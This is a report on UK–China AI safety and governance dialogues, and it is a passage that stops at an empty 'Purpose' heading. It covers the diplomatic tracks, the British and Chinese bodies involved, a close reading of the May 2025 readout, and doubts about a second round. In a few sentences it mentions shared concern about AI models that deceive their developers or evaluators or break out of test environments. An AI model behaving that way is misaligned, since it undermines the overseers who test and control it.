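# UK–China dialogues on AI safety and governance: how they are organised, who takes part and what they have produced

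## What these dialogues are and who takes part

British and Chinese officials, scholars and scientists meet to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and the rules that should govern it. The two governments have had their own channel for these talks since May 2025. A few think tanks and universities hold separate meetings, and both countries send people to larger international gatherings on AI. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) attributes the possibility of such talks to concerns the two governments share. Neither wants an AI model, whichever country built it, to help a terrorist with a biological weapon, and neither wants a model that deceives its own developers in its armed forces or critical infrastructure. Singer considered this common ground narrow. It does not include, for example, China's requirement that AI-generated content reflect "core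 socialist values".

### The tracks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks according to the capacity in which participants speak. Track one meetings are talks between governments, in which officials speak in their official capacity. The UK–China AI Dialogue, which the two foreign ministries co-chaired in Beijing on 20 May 2025, was a track one meeting. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the readout (a government's own published summary of a meeting) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists every department that sent someone.

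Track two dialogues are talks between non-officials, such as scholars, scientists, retired officials and company staff, who hope to inform policy but cannot commit anyone to it. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief on US–China talks by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly defines them as informal contact between private citizens. The clearest UK–China example on record is about cyber security, a subject close to AI. On 6–7 March 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, and iGCU, a Peking University institute, brought nearly twenty people together in Beijing to discuss ransomware and other cybercrime. iGCU's notice, *The First Edition of China-UK Think Tank Dialogue on Cyber Security* (2025), lists participants from universities such as Fudan and University College London and from firms such as A&O Shearman (law) and RELX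 (data). It does not list AI among the topics. The same hosts held a second round on 12–13 January 2026, as they reported in *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026).

Outsiders can explore a question before their governments have fully worked out a position on it, which the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) gives as one reason to involve them even when officials can talk. Brookings, based in Washington, has run a track two series with Tsinghua University for years.

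Track 1.5 lies between the two. The meeting is unofficial, but IAPS notes that some government officials take part, usually in a personal capacity, alongside outside experts. No UK–China track 1.5 dialogue on AI has been publicly confirmed. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation described below, counted only eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues focused on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to spring 2024. Two of the eight dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Most participants were foreign policy and military specialists, with fewer scientists and company staff.

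### One person, several capacities

A track label describes the capacity in which someone speaks at a dialogue, but it is a poor guide to their other roles, especially on the Chinese side. As a scholar, Xue Lan heads an AI policy institute at Tsinghua and has signed joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. He is also an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the source for these details and the fullest English account of the people involved. Fu Ying, who runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi, a professor at the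 Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy and has served on a United Nations advisory body.

The overlap follows from how Chinese policy is made. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main channels through which ideas reach the leadership. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. British participants can't treat what Xue says at a track two meeting as the Chinese government's position, or hold Beijing to it. But he probably speaks with that position in mind, and what he hears may be passed on outside the university.

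### The British bodies

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the Foreign Office) leads on relations with China. Its director for international science and technology, Chris Jones, was the British co-chair in May 2025. The Foreign Office can agree to a meeting and decide what Britain says there, but it has no authority over AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for domestic AI policy, including any future bill. It also sent officials to Beijing, as did the Cabinet Office, the Department for Business and Trade and the British Embassy.

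The science department also houses the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. Singer and colleagues put its founding budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. AISI can examine a model and report its findings to ministers, but it cannot license a model or take one off the market. Because its staff are officials, even a technical meeting with them is not track two. AISI has approached Chinese organisations, and it provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Its closer partners are outside China. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, spoke about sharing AISI's lessons with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle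 powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

British universities and think tanks choose their own Chinese partners and set their own agendas. RUSI is independent of the government, as is Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. They can draft proposals and hold meetings, but their work reaches policy only if an official takes it up.

### The Chinese bodies

No single Chinese ministry runs AI policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written for the US–China case, names at least eight state bodies involved, including the army and the ministries for state security and public security. Of the eight, all but these three appear on the list of attendees for May 2025.

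The Foreign Ministry runs the channel with Britain. Sun Xiaobo, then head of its arms control department, was the Chinese co-chair; by July 2026 his title was Coordinator for AI Affairs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026)). The ministry speaks for China abroad and can agree to further talks, but it does not supervise Chinese developers. That work falls mostly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which has shaped the AI rules with the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The science ministry sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit. The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models, and some of its former leaders have gone on to government posts. The National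 Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and has lately taken a larger role in AI.

Tsinghua and Peking universities are the most likely hosts for British visitors, though neither can make decisions for the state. Tsinghua has the stronger position in AI, with Xue's institute, Fu's centre and Andrew Yao, who convenes IDAIS and has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Peking University has so far taken part in UK–China talks only through the cyber security series with RUSI.

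The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI summit, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* quotes its website, which describes its task as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with them. But CnAISDA is little like AISI. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, CAICT and two state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. The association does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, but it remained unclear which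 department gave that support and on what terms.

An understanding with CnAISDA would therefore not bind any ministry, and an organiser with a technical question may do better to approach one of its members directly. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey from the year before CnAISDA's launch, matched testing to CAICT, international cooperation to Xue's institute, and standards to TC260, a committee within China's official standards system.

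Of the Chinese bodies described here, Concordia AI has the weakest ties to the state. It publishes research and a newsletter on AI safety in China and convenes meetings. According to its *AI Safety in China*, in July 2026 it released a new version of a platform that monitors risks from frontier models, and it held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main AI event. It has no decision-making power, but many foreigners first learn from its English-language work what Chinese institutions are doing.

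### Frontier risk and regulation in each country

At the Bletchley summit, Britain defined "frontier" AI to include "highly capable general-purpose AI models" and narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The government is concerned about deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons development, and about loss of human control over these systems. Britain has no general AI statute, and regulators apply existing law in their own sectors. The data protection authority, for example, deals with personal data in AI systems much as it does elsewhere. AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree.

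Chinese leaders now use similar language about control. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this line in a collection of encouraging statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. However, the Chinese word for safety also means security, and Chinese regulation developed around controlling online content. Its binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, explained the system to The Indian Express in September 2026. Some services must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch, and providers must then police content and label AI-generated material. Regulators may inspect training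 data and algorithms. A TC260 framework covers frontier risks, such as models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. A developer that only releases a model for download may not count as providing a public service.

### Timeline

The Strategic Dialogue in this list is the regular meeting of the British and Chinese foreign ministers, which covers all subjects.

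- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attends, as Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, reported, and signs the Bletchley Declaration.
- 18 October 2024: Foreign Secretary David Lammy meets Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing.
- February 2025: CnAISDA launches in Paris.
- 13 February 2025: The 10th Strategic Dialogue takes place in London. The ministers include AI among areas for cooperation, according to CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025).
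- 6–7 March 2025: RUSI and Peking University hold their first cyber security dialogue.
- 20 May 2025: The UK–China AI Dialogue meets in Beijing.
- 26–28 July 2025: Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference, with opening remarks by Premier Li Qiang (Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025)).
- January 2026: RUSI and Peking University meet again. Keir Starmer makes the first visit to China by a British prime minister in eight years, by the count in China Daily's *Strategic dialogue conducive to keeping Sino-UK ties on right track of progress* (2026).
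- 2 June 2026: Wang Yi and Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper hold the 11th Strategic Dialogue in Beijing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026)). Cooper lists AI among areas for deeper cooperation, according to China's State Council (2026).
- July 2026: Xi Jinping gives the keynote address at the Shanghai conference, as recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).
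- September 2026: The United States and China agree to open a new two-country dialogue on AI.

### Limits of the public record

Most unofficial meetings are confidential. Many follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what was said but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Organisers can set stricter or looser rules. The US–China track two dialogue on the digital economy, which met in Beijing in October 2025, kept its discussions off the record but published the names of both delegations and an agreed text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The notices from RUSI's partner in Beijing list institutions and topics but not speakers or conclusions.

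Organisers often have a reason for keeping these talks private. In the Brookings–Tsinghua talks both sides "deliberately worked with discretion", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Privacy also lets the organisers decide what outsiders learn. Fu's centre at Tsinghua (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four China–Europe meetings on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025. The public account is the hosts' own summary, CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2026. An agreed text of this kind is good evidence of what both sides were willing to endorse, but weak evidence of what they argued about. A meeting that published nothing may have been useless, or it may have been more candid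 than the others.

Official talks also leave little public record. The Chinese readout of the May 2025 dialogue is two paragraphs long. The first mostly lists names and departments, and the readout describes the discussion as "an in-depth exchange of views".

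## The government channel from Bletchley to the AI Dialogue

### The invitation to Bletchley

The official channel began in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak argued that no AI strategy could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Liz Truss, a former prime minister from his own party, wrote asking him to reconsider, and the argument over engagement has continued in Britain since. Beijing had accepted the invitation, but two days before the summit it might still have pulled out, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Washington had just tightened export controls on advanced AI chips, and a day later Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

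The invitation was consistent with Britain's wider China policy. The government's 2023 foreign policy review called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" but left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations", depending on Beijing's choices. Chatham House also pointed out that several G7 leaders were expected to stay away, so a Chinese delegation would add weight to the event.

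China attended the Bletchley summit and its vice minister spoke there, Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. It is harder to establish which sessions the delegation joined. Catherine West, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that China had taken part at vice-ministerial level, but her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025), does not list the sessions. An organiser citing Bletchley as a precedent can safely say that China attended and spoke, but not that it attended the whole programme.

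Britain and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, according to the *FST letter on AI governance* (2025) by Spencer Livermore, a Treasury minister. The declaration is a political statement without legal force. Its signatories agreed to identify shared AI safety risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country was to develop its own policies in proportion to the risk and cooperate with the others where appropriate, and the signatories accepted that their approaches might differ. The declaration mentions risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. It does not set up a joint project between Britain and China or require either to report to the other.

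The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised the Bletchley summit's role in international AI governance. It also noted that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI. British officials who want to raise frontier risks can therefore start from the Bletchley Declaration, which China has already signed.

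### Contacts before the dialogue

West also said in her March 2025 answer that Foreign Office officials had kept up "regular contact with Chinese counterparts on AI safety issues" since Bletchley. She gave no dates, names or subjects for these contacts, and there is no sign that they had led to an agreement.

Two months earlier, in a debate on economic talks with China, Lord St John of Bletso had asked Livermore which bilateral agreements on AI governance were under discussion. Livermore replied that this was the first question of the debate he could not answer, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue Debate* (2025). In a follow-up letter, dated 27 January 2024 but evidently written in 2025, he listed the AI Safety Institute's agreement with its American counterpart, a Council of Europe convention, the coming Paris summit, and work through the G7, G20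 and United Nations. He mentioned no agreement with China and no talks about one. As a Treasury minister relying on briefings from other officials, he might not have known what the Foreign Office was planning, but his letter suggests that no agreement with China was close to being signed.

AI then came up at the 10th Strategic Dialogue in London on 13 February 2025. The China-Britain Business Council's summary of accounts of the visit, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue*, reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, briefly joined one of Wang's meetings and named AI among the areas suitable for more collaboration, along with trade, investment, clean energy and climate change. The claim that the two governments agreed to deepen cooperation on AI comes from China's Foreign Ministry, which included it in its list of agreements, in an item that also covered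 financial services and clean energy. According to the same summary, David Lammy, then foreign secretary, said he had raised Ukraine, the Middle East, Hong Kong and Chinese sanctions on British MPs.

The AI Dialogue met three months later. The February meeting may have given officials political backing to arrange it, though neither government has described how the dialogue came about. The Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, did not mention it in a speech on AI to a business forum six days before it met. In *Keynote Address by Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang*, Zheng (2025) said that the two countries had had "some exchanges on AI" and gave two examples: the Chinese delegation to Bletchley and British participation in a meeting of the Group of Friends, a body that China helped to found at the United Nations to promote AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries.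 He then said that the results of five official dialogues, on strategy, economics and finance, energy, health and military affairs, needed following up, and that other dialogues needed restarting.

Zheng also complained that some people in Britain "overstretch the concept of national security" and disrupt scientific exchange. He wanted risk testing and assessment for AI, and invited Britain to send a senior delegation to the Shanghai conference that July. His speech is much more detailed than the readout that followed, so it is the best public guide to what Beijing wanted from Britain on AI that month.

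### The Chinese readout, line by line

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its readout just before midnight on 20 May 2025. The first paragraph names the co-chairs and the departments.

Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the ministry's Department of Arms Control, chaired for China. Despite his department's name, the readout doesn't mention military AI, and neither side listed a defence ministry. His role suggests that China organised the meeting around its subject rather than around relations with Britain. When American and Chinese officials held AI talks after their leaders met in San Francisco, China gave the lead mainly to its department for North America and Oceania, not to the agencies that usually handle technical AI governance negotiations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Having a chair who works on the subject probably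 made a substantive discussion easier, but it isn't evidence that one took place.

Chris Jones, the British co-chair, came from the equivalent part of the Foreign Office. The ministry called him director of the International Science and Technology Department. Sun Ye's report for the state broadcaster, *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (2025), called him director of Technology and Analysis. The difference matters only for the question, discussed below, of whether a second round took place.

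Alongside the Foreign Ministry, the Chinese side included the National Development and Reform Commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The British side therefore met China's main civilian regulators of AI.

Officials from Britain's science and business departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy in Beijing joined Jones. AISI is not named separately. Its staff could have attended as part of the science department, but nobody has confirmed whether they did. The ministry named only the chairs and did not say how many people attended.

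The second paragraph, on substance, has three sentences. According to the first, the two sides "had an in-depth exchange of views" on the opportunities and challenges of AI development and on their own policies. Diplomats use such phrases for meetings of very different quality, but the sentence does show that each side discussed its domestic policy, which is useful to know because their regulatory systems differ so much.

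In the second sentence, both sides "expressed support" for further exchanges, mutual learning and practical cooperation, which is weaker than agreeing to them. The ministry gave no example of practical cooperation, so the phrase could cover anything from a shared test method to a conference invitation. The stated purpose is the "sound, safe, and orderly" development of AI in both countries. Sun Ye and Concordia AI both used "healthy" instead of "sound" in their translations. An argument that depends on one English adjective in this text is therefore weak, especially if the adjective is "safe", because the Chinese word has a double meaning.

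The third sentence contains what the two sides "agreed" to do. There are four items:

- maintain communication and coordination on global AI governance;
- advance the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation that the UN adopted at its Summit of the Future in 2024;
- help developing countries strengthen capacity building, meaning the skills and infrastructure to use AI;
- ensure that AI develops for good and for everyone's benefit.

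The first item concerns the channel itself and comes closest to promising that talks will continue. The last is too general to test. The middle two are commitments to work through the United Nations, and they closely match what China was already promoting. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), reported that the Group of Friends had met in New York on 6 May, with more than 70 countries and organisations represented, and that the Chinese Foreign Ministry had hosted a training workshop in Beijing from 12 to 17 May for 37 people from 35 developing countries. Britain may well have been happy to endorse this work, since it had taken part in the group. But the agreed points reflect China's priorities that spring far more clearly than Britain's.

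The ministry's readout names no frontier risks, although the declaration China signed in 2023 did. Concordia AI thought Britain might have raised frontier safety, given its record, but could not confirm it. The readout also mentions no joint project, working group or named contact point, and gives no date or host city for another round. It records no disagreement, even on subjects that usually divide the two governments, such as security restrictions on technology. Officials may have discussed all of these things, but the ministry chose what to publish, and its choices suggest what Beijing wanted known.

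On the same day, the British delegation also visited the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing whose founders include Alibaba, Tencent and China's internet registry. China Daily (2025) named another British participant, Amit Thapar, head of international AI policy at the science department. He was probably at the government talks as well, though the readout does not name him. Jones described Britain's AI strategy and, by this account, expressed willingness to work more closely with the organisation and take part in its events. His hosts invited British officials, companies and institutions to their annual summit in Wuzhen. The Chinese experts included Wang Wei, the chief operating officer of Weibo, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's AI advisory body. This meeting, too, is known only from Chinese reporting.

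### Whether Britain published its own account

Britain appears never to have issued a readout of the AI Dialogue. Concordia AI found none when it wrote about the meeting shortly afterwards, and ministers did not provide one in their later answers to Parliament.

The most likely explanation for the absence of a British text is routine diplomatic practice. In October 2025 an MP asked the Foreign Office to publish all contacts between ministers or senior officials and China since that July. Seema Malhotra, a junior minister, replied that ministers' meetings could be found on the government website or on their social media accounts, but that "we do not publish details of all official level contact with China". She called this usual diplomatic practice. No minister chaired the AI Dialogue, so the same policy would cover it. The absence of a British text is therefore poor evidence that the meeting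 went badly or that the British government was embarrassed by it.

Ministers have also not mentioned the dialogue when answering questions to which it was relevant. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked what the government was doing to strengthen bilateral and multilateral AI partnerships. She named Canada, France, the Netherlands, the United States, the summit series and several international organisations, but not China, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She may have been listing only arrangements with funding or a signed text, and the AI Dialogue is not known to have either. In a Lords session on global AI governance on 23 June 2026, a peer said that international agreements depended on China's willingness to enter into them. The minister replied about British computing capacity and investment, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*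 (2026). That exchange is weaker evidence, because the peer then asked about British sovereignty in AI before the minister replied.

As a result, the Chinese readout has become the record of the meeting by default. An organiser who wants a British readout of a future round would have to get the two sides to agree on a text beforehand or have a minister take part.

### AI in the high-level meetings of 2026

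AI seems to have had a small place in the following year's diplomacy. Starmer went to Beijing in January 2026. The UK government's account of his talks there with Premier Li, *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026), covers the economic dialogues that the two countries had revived, a partnership to help British services companies, national security and climate change. It does not mention AI. The omission is informative because the government wrote the account itself and could include the subjects it cared about most, though the account covers only one of the visit's meetings.

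AI reappeared in one phrase of China's account of the 11th Strategic Dialogue, held in Beijing on 2 June 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, was willing to deepen cooperation in "trade, finance, energy, artificial intelligence, climate change and other fields", and to "advance institutional dialogue". Wang Yi's reported remarks do not mention AI, though he asked Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way", much the same complaint that Zheng had made a year earlier. The ministry had presented AI cooperation as agreed in February 2025, but this time it presented a British offer and recorded no Chinese reply. The difference may only reflect drafting style, and it does not show that Beijing had lost interest.

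Cooper also discussed AI outside the formal talks, meeting in Shenzhen with Shaoshan Liu, who directs research on AI for robots and other physical machines at an institute there. Liu (2026) recalled the discussion in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*.

### Whether there has been a second round

The UK and China may have held a second AI Dialogue in 2026. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), published by MLex, a news service for lawyers and regulators, is dated 20 May 2026 and reports a dialogue in Beijing "on Wednesday". If the date is right, the two sides met again exactly a year after the first round.

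The date supports this reading, since 20 May was a Wednesday in 2026 and a Tuesday in 2025. Almost all the other evidence counts against it. MLex gives the same co-chairs, the same four Chinese bodies, the same British departments and the same points of agreement as the 2025 readout. It also gives Jones the title that Sun Ye used in 2025. No page from China's Foreign Ministry on a 2026 round has turned up in English or Chinese, although the ministry publicised the first round on the day it took place. The ministry also did not mention a second round in its account of the Strategic Dialogue, held less than two weeks later, although one would have been an obvious example of the "institutional dialogue" that Cooper wanted to advance.

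MLex's item numbers rise with their dates, and the number of the supposed May item is only nine below that of MLex's *China, UK highlight cooperation in trade, AI at Beijing dialogue* (2026), which is stamped 4 June 2026. Someone at MLex probably processed the old statement in early June, took it for a new one and worked out the weekday from the wrong year. This inference does not prove that the two sides failed to meet.

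Nothing confirms a second round. Until one of the governments does, it is safest to say that the dialogue has met once, on 20 May 2025. MLex attached the Chinese statement to its item for subscribers, so anyone with access can at least check the date.

### Two adjoining channels

Two other government channels come close to AI, one through cyber security and the other through research.

In January 2026, shortly before Starmer's visit, Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) reported that British and Chinese security officials had set up a Cyber Dialogue. Its sources spoke anonymously because the agreement was not public. They described a forum for officials to discuss deterrence privately, improve communication and keep incidents from escalating. The Cyber Dialogue is separate from the think-tank meetings on cyber security run by RUSI and Peking University.

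The evidence for the forum is thinner than the headline suggests. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and China reach out across cyber no-man's land*, the British government is understood to have declined to comment, and the two sides were still exploring the forum rather than having established it. The article also reports that officials did not expect the forum to stop Chinese attacks on British targets, only that it might limit the danger. A month earlier, Britain had imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over cyberattacks on more than 80 targets. Michael Bell, who runs a security company, compared the plan with the hotline that Washington and Beijing set up in 2015, and said that year's agreement "produced results until it didn't".

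Neither report lists AI on the Cyber Dialogue's agenda. Officials could reasonably raise an attack carried out with AI in either channel. If the Cyber Dialogue works as Bloomberg's sources described, it would suit a live incident better, because it puts security officials in direct contact. The departments at the AI Dialogue would be better suited to discussing how to test a model's hacking ability before release. No public document shows how the two governments divide the subject between the two channels.

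The research channel is much better documented. Lord Vallance, the British science minister, and Chen Jiachang, a Chinese vice minister, co-chaired a meeting of the UK–China Joint Commission on science and technology in Beijing on 11 November 2025. The UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025) lists four fields chosen for joint research, none of which is AI: climate change and environment, planetary sciences and astronomy, health, and agriculture and food.

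They added that some work even within these four fields would be ineligible for government support because of each country's national security and legal requirements. Before the meeting they had held workshops on data and intellectual property, on climate and on health. Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets 'mutually beneficial' research with China trip* reported that the trip came amid worries about the theft of research. Britain already had export controls and a vetting scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. The commission gave no reason for leaving AI out, but security is an obvious possibility.

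A UK–China project on AI safety therefore could not rely on the commission's list as evidence of government support. A study that used AI as a tool in health or climate research might fit the list, subject to the security conditions, but work on the models themselves would need separate clearance from the start. The two ministers agreed to continue discussing cooperation through a working group before the commission's next meeting, and researchers could direct questions about such projects to that group.

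The joint statement is also a benchmark for the AI Dialogue. Both governments endorsed it, and it sets out priorities, exclusions, preparatory workshops and a route for follow-up. British and Chinese officials can evidently produce such a document in a sensitive area when they choose to.

### The Burnham government and China's AI coordinator

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. *China seeks enhanced cooperation with UK under new premier* (Latif, 2026) reported on 21 July that Beijing had responded with standard language about mutual respect and handling differences properly. UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2026) listed a question for 22 July on Xi's call in Shanghai for "extensive international cooperation" on AI, so the official record for that day may contain the new government's first statement on the matter.

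Burnham and Xi spoke by telephone on 8 September, and this time both sides published accounts. *China's Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises both. In the Chinese account, Xi proposed cooperation on technology, education, healthcare and finance and called both countries "major technology powers". Downing Street mentioned economic growth and living standards, then the subjects on which Burnham had pressed Xi: domestic security, Ukraine, Hong Kong, human rights and consular cases. In Reuters' report, only the Chinese account mentions technology. Someone who read that account alone would have thought the conversation friendlier and more focused on technology than Downing Street described.

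Two weeks later Burnham made AI the main theme of his first speech to the UN General Assembly. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", the Otago Daily Times reported in *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. On the way to New York he had cited "decent relations" with China and India among Britain's advantages, according to the same newspaper's *Burnham wants to show 'connection' with Trump*. In the speech he listed China among the countries Britain works with, according to the Norwegian translation in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* (2026).

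China belongs to the G20, so Burnham will need its agreement for any standards adopted there, and that will not be easy to get. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that shortly before the assembly, more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither China nor the United States endorsed the idea. The AI Dialogue would be a natural place for British officials to test Chinese views before the G20 meets in Manchester, but as of early October 2026 the new government had not publicly mentioned the dialogue or announced another round.

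Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese co-chair in 2025, now has a post devoted to AI. He appeared as the Foreign Ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs at a press conference in Shanghai on 7 July 2026, where he spoke about global governance and help for developing countries (*Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press Conference*, 2026). These were also the main themes of the May 2025 readout. In August he and the UN's deputy secretary-general addressed a meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). If the Foreign Office wants to propose a second round, Sun is the obvious person to approach.

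### How to read a one-sided readout

Many meetings with China have only one official account. The steps below take about an hour for a text as short as the May 2025 one.

1. Find the original on the issuing ministry's own website and confirm the date, including the year and the day of the week. Treat summaries by news services as pointers to the original.
2. Compare the English with the Chinese, or ask someone who can. Mark any word that has more than one reasonable translation, and do not rest a conclusion on it.
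3. Sort the sentences by verb. "Agreed" is stronger than "expressed support", which is stronger than "exchanged views". A statement attributed to one side, such as Cooper's offer on AI, commits only that side, and then only if the account is accurate.
4. Set each agreed point beside what the two governments were saying in the preceding weeks. A point that matches only the issuing government's existing programme is weak evidence that the other side cared about it.
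5. Check for the things a working channel needs: a next date, a responsible official on each side, a named task and a deadline. Record which of them are missing.
6. Look for the other government's account in press releases, answers to parliamentary questions and embassy posts, and for reports by anyone else the delegation met. Find out whether that government normally publishes anything about meetings at this level before treating its silence as meaningful.
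7. Write up the result under three headings: confirmed by both sides, reported by one side, and unknown. For the AI Dialogue, most of what is known about the discussion belongs under the second heading, and whether anyone raised frontier risks belongs under the third.

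## Setting up an unofficial two-country dialogue

An organiser can start an unofficial dialogue without waiting for the two governments, but has few models to copy. The fullest manual is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which is about meetings of mainly technical experts from American and Chinese institutions, with nobody speaking for a government. Much of its advice draws on the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control, and on handbooks of track two diplomacy written mostly for violent conflicts. Guest, Aird and Heide also relied on their own judgement, and acknowledged that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. Their recommendations are reasoned analogies, which nobody has tested on Britain and China. They mostly suit track two meetings, though IAPS expected many of the points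 in its track two brief to apply to track 1.5 as well.

### The nearest UK–China precedent

The best-documented UK–China example is the Think Tank Dialogue on Cyber Security, run by RUSI and Peking University. Its stated subject is cyber security, not AI. The details below come from two short notices by Peking University's iGCU.

| | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6–7 March 2025 | 12–13 January 2026 |
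| Place | Peking University | Not published |
| Size | Nearly twenty people | Not published |
| Chinese institutions named, besides the host | Fudan, Beihang, Beijing Normal and Tongji universities; Shanghai Institutes for International Studies; Shanghai Data Research Institute | Beihang and Beijing Normal universities |
| British institutions and firms named, besides RUSI | University College London, A&O Shearman, RELX | University College London, University of Portsmouth, A&O Shearman, RELX, LexisNexis Risk Solutions |
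| Topics | "Commodity-level" cybercrime, ransomware, future threats, technology convergence | Ransomware, countermeasures, cybercrime across borders |
| Known published result | A notice, 9 April 2025 | A notice, 11 February 2026 |

The hosts chose a narrow subject, crime that harms both countries, and met again about ten months later. Five of the outside institutions named in the first notice also appear in the second, so the series has kept a core of participants. The Beijing meeting appears in the first notice as the "first offline session", which suggests that the two sides had already met online. Neither notice contains a recommendation, a joint paper or the name of a funder. The series is good evidence that British and Chinese experts can hold repeated talks on a security subject, but much weaker evidence that the same people would talk usefully about frontier AI, where the two countries'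 companies compete.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led an expert report for the World Internet Conference with about 40 contributors, according to AI Safety in China. The report wasn't a two-country dialogue, but partners who are not ready to host a meeting could start by writing a paper together, because they can work remotely and each contributor can get the text approved at home.

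Other UK–China meetings may take place in private, so before starting a new dialogue, an organiser should ask the Foreign Office and the likely Chinese hosts whether something similar already exists.

### Purpose

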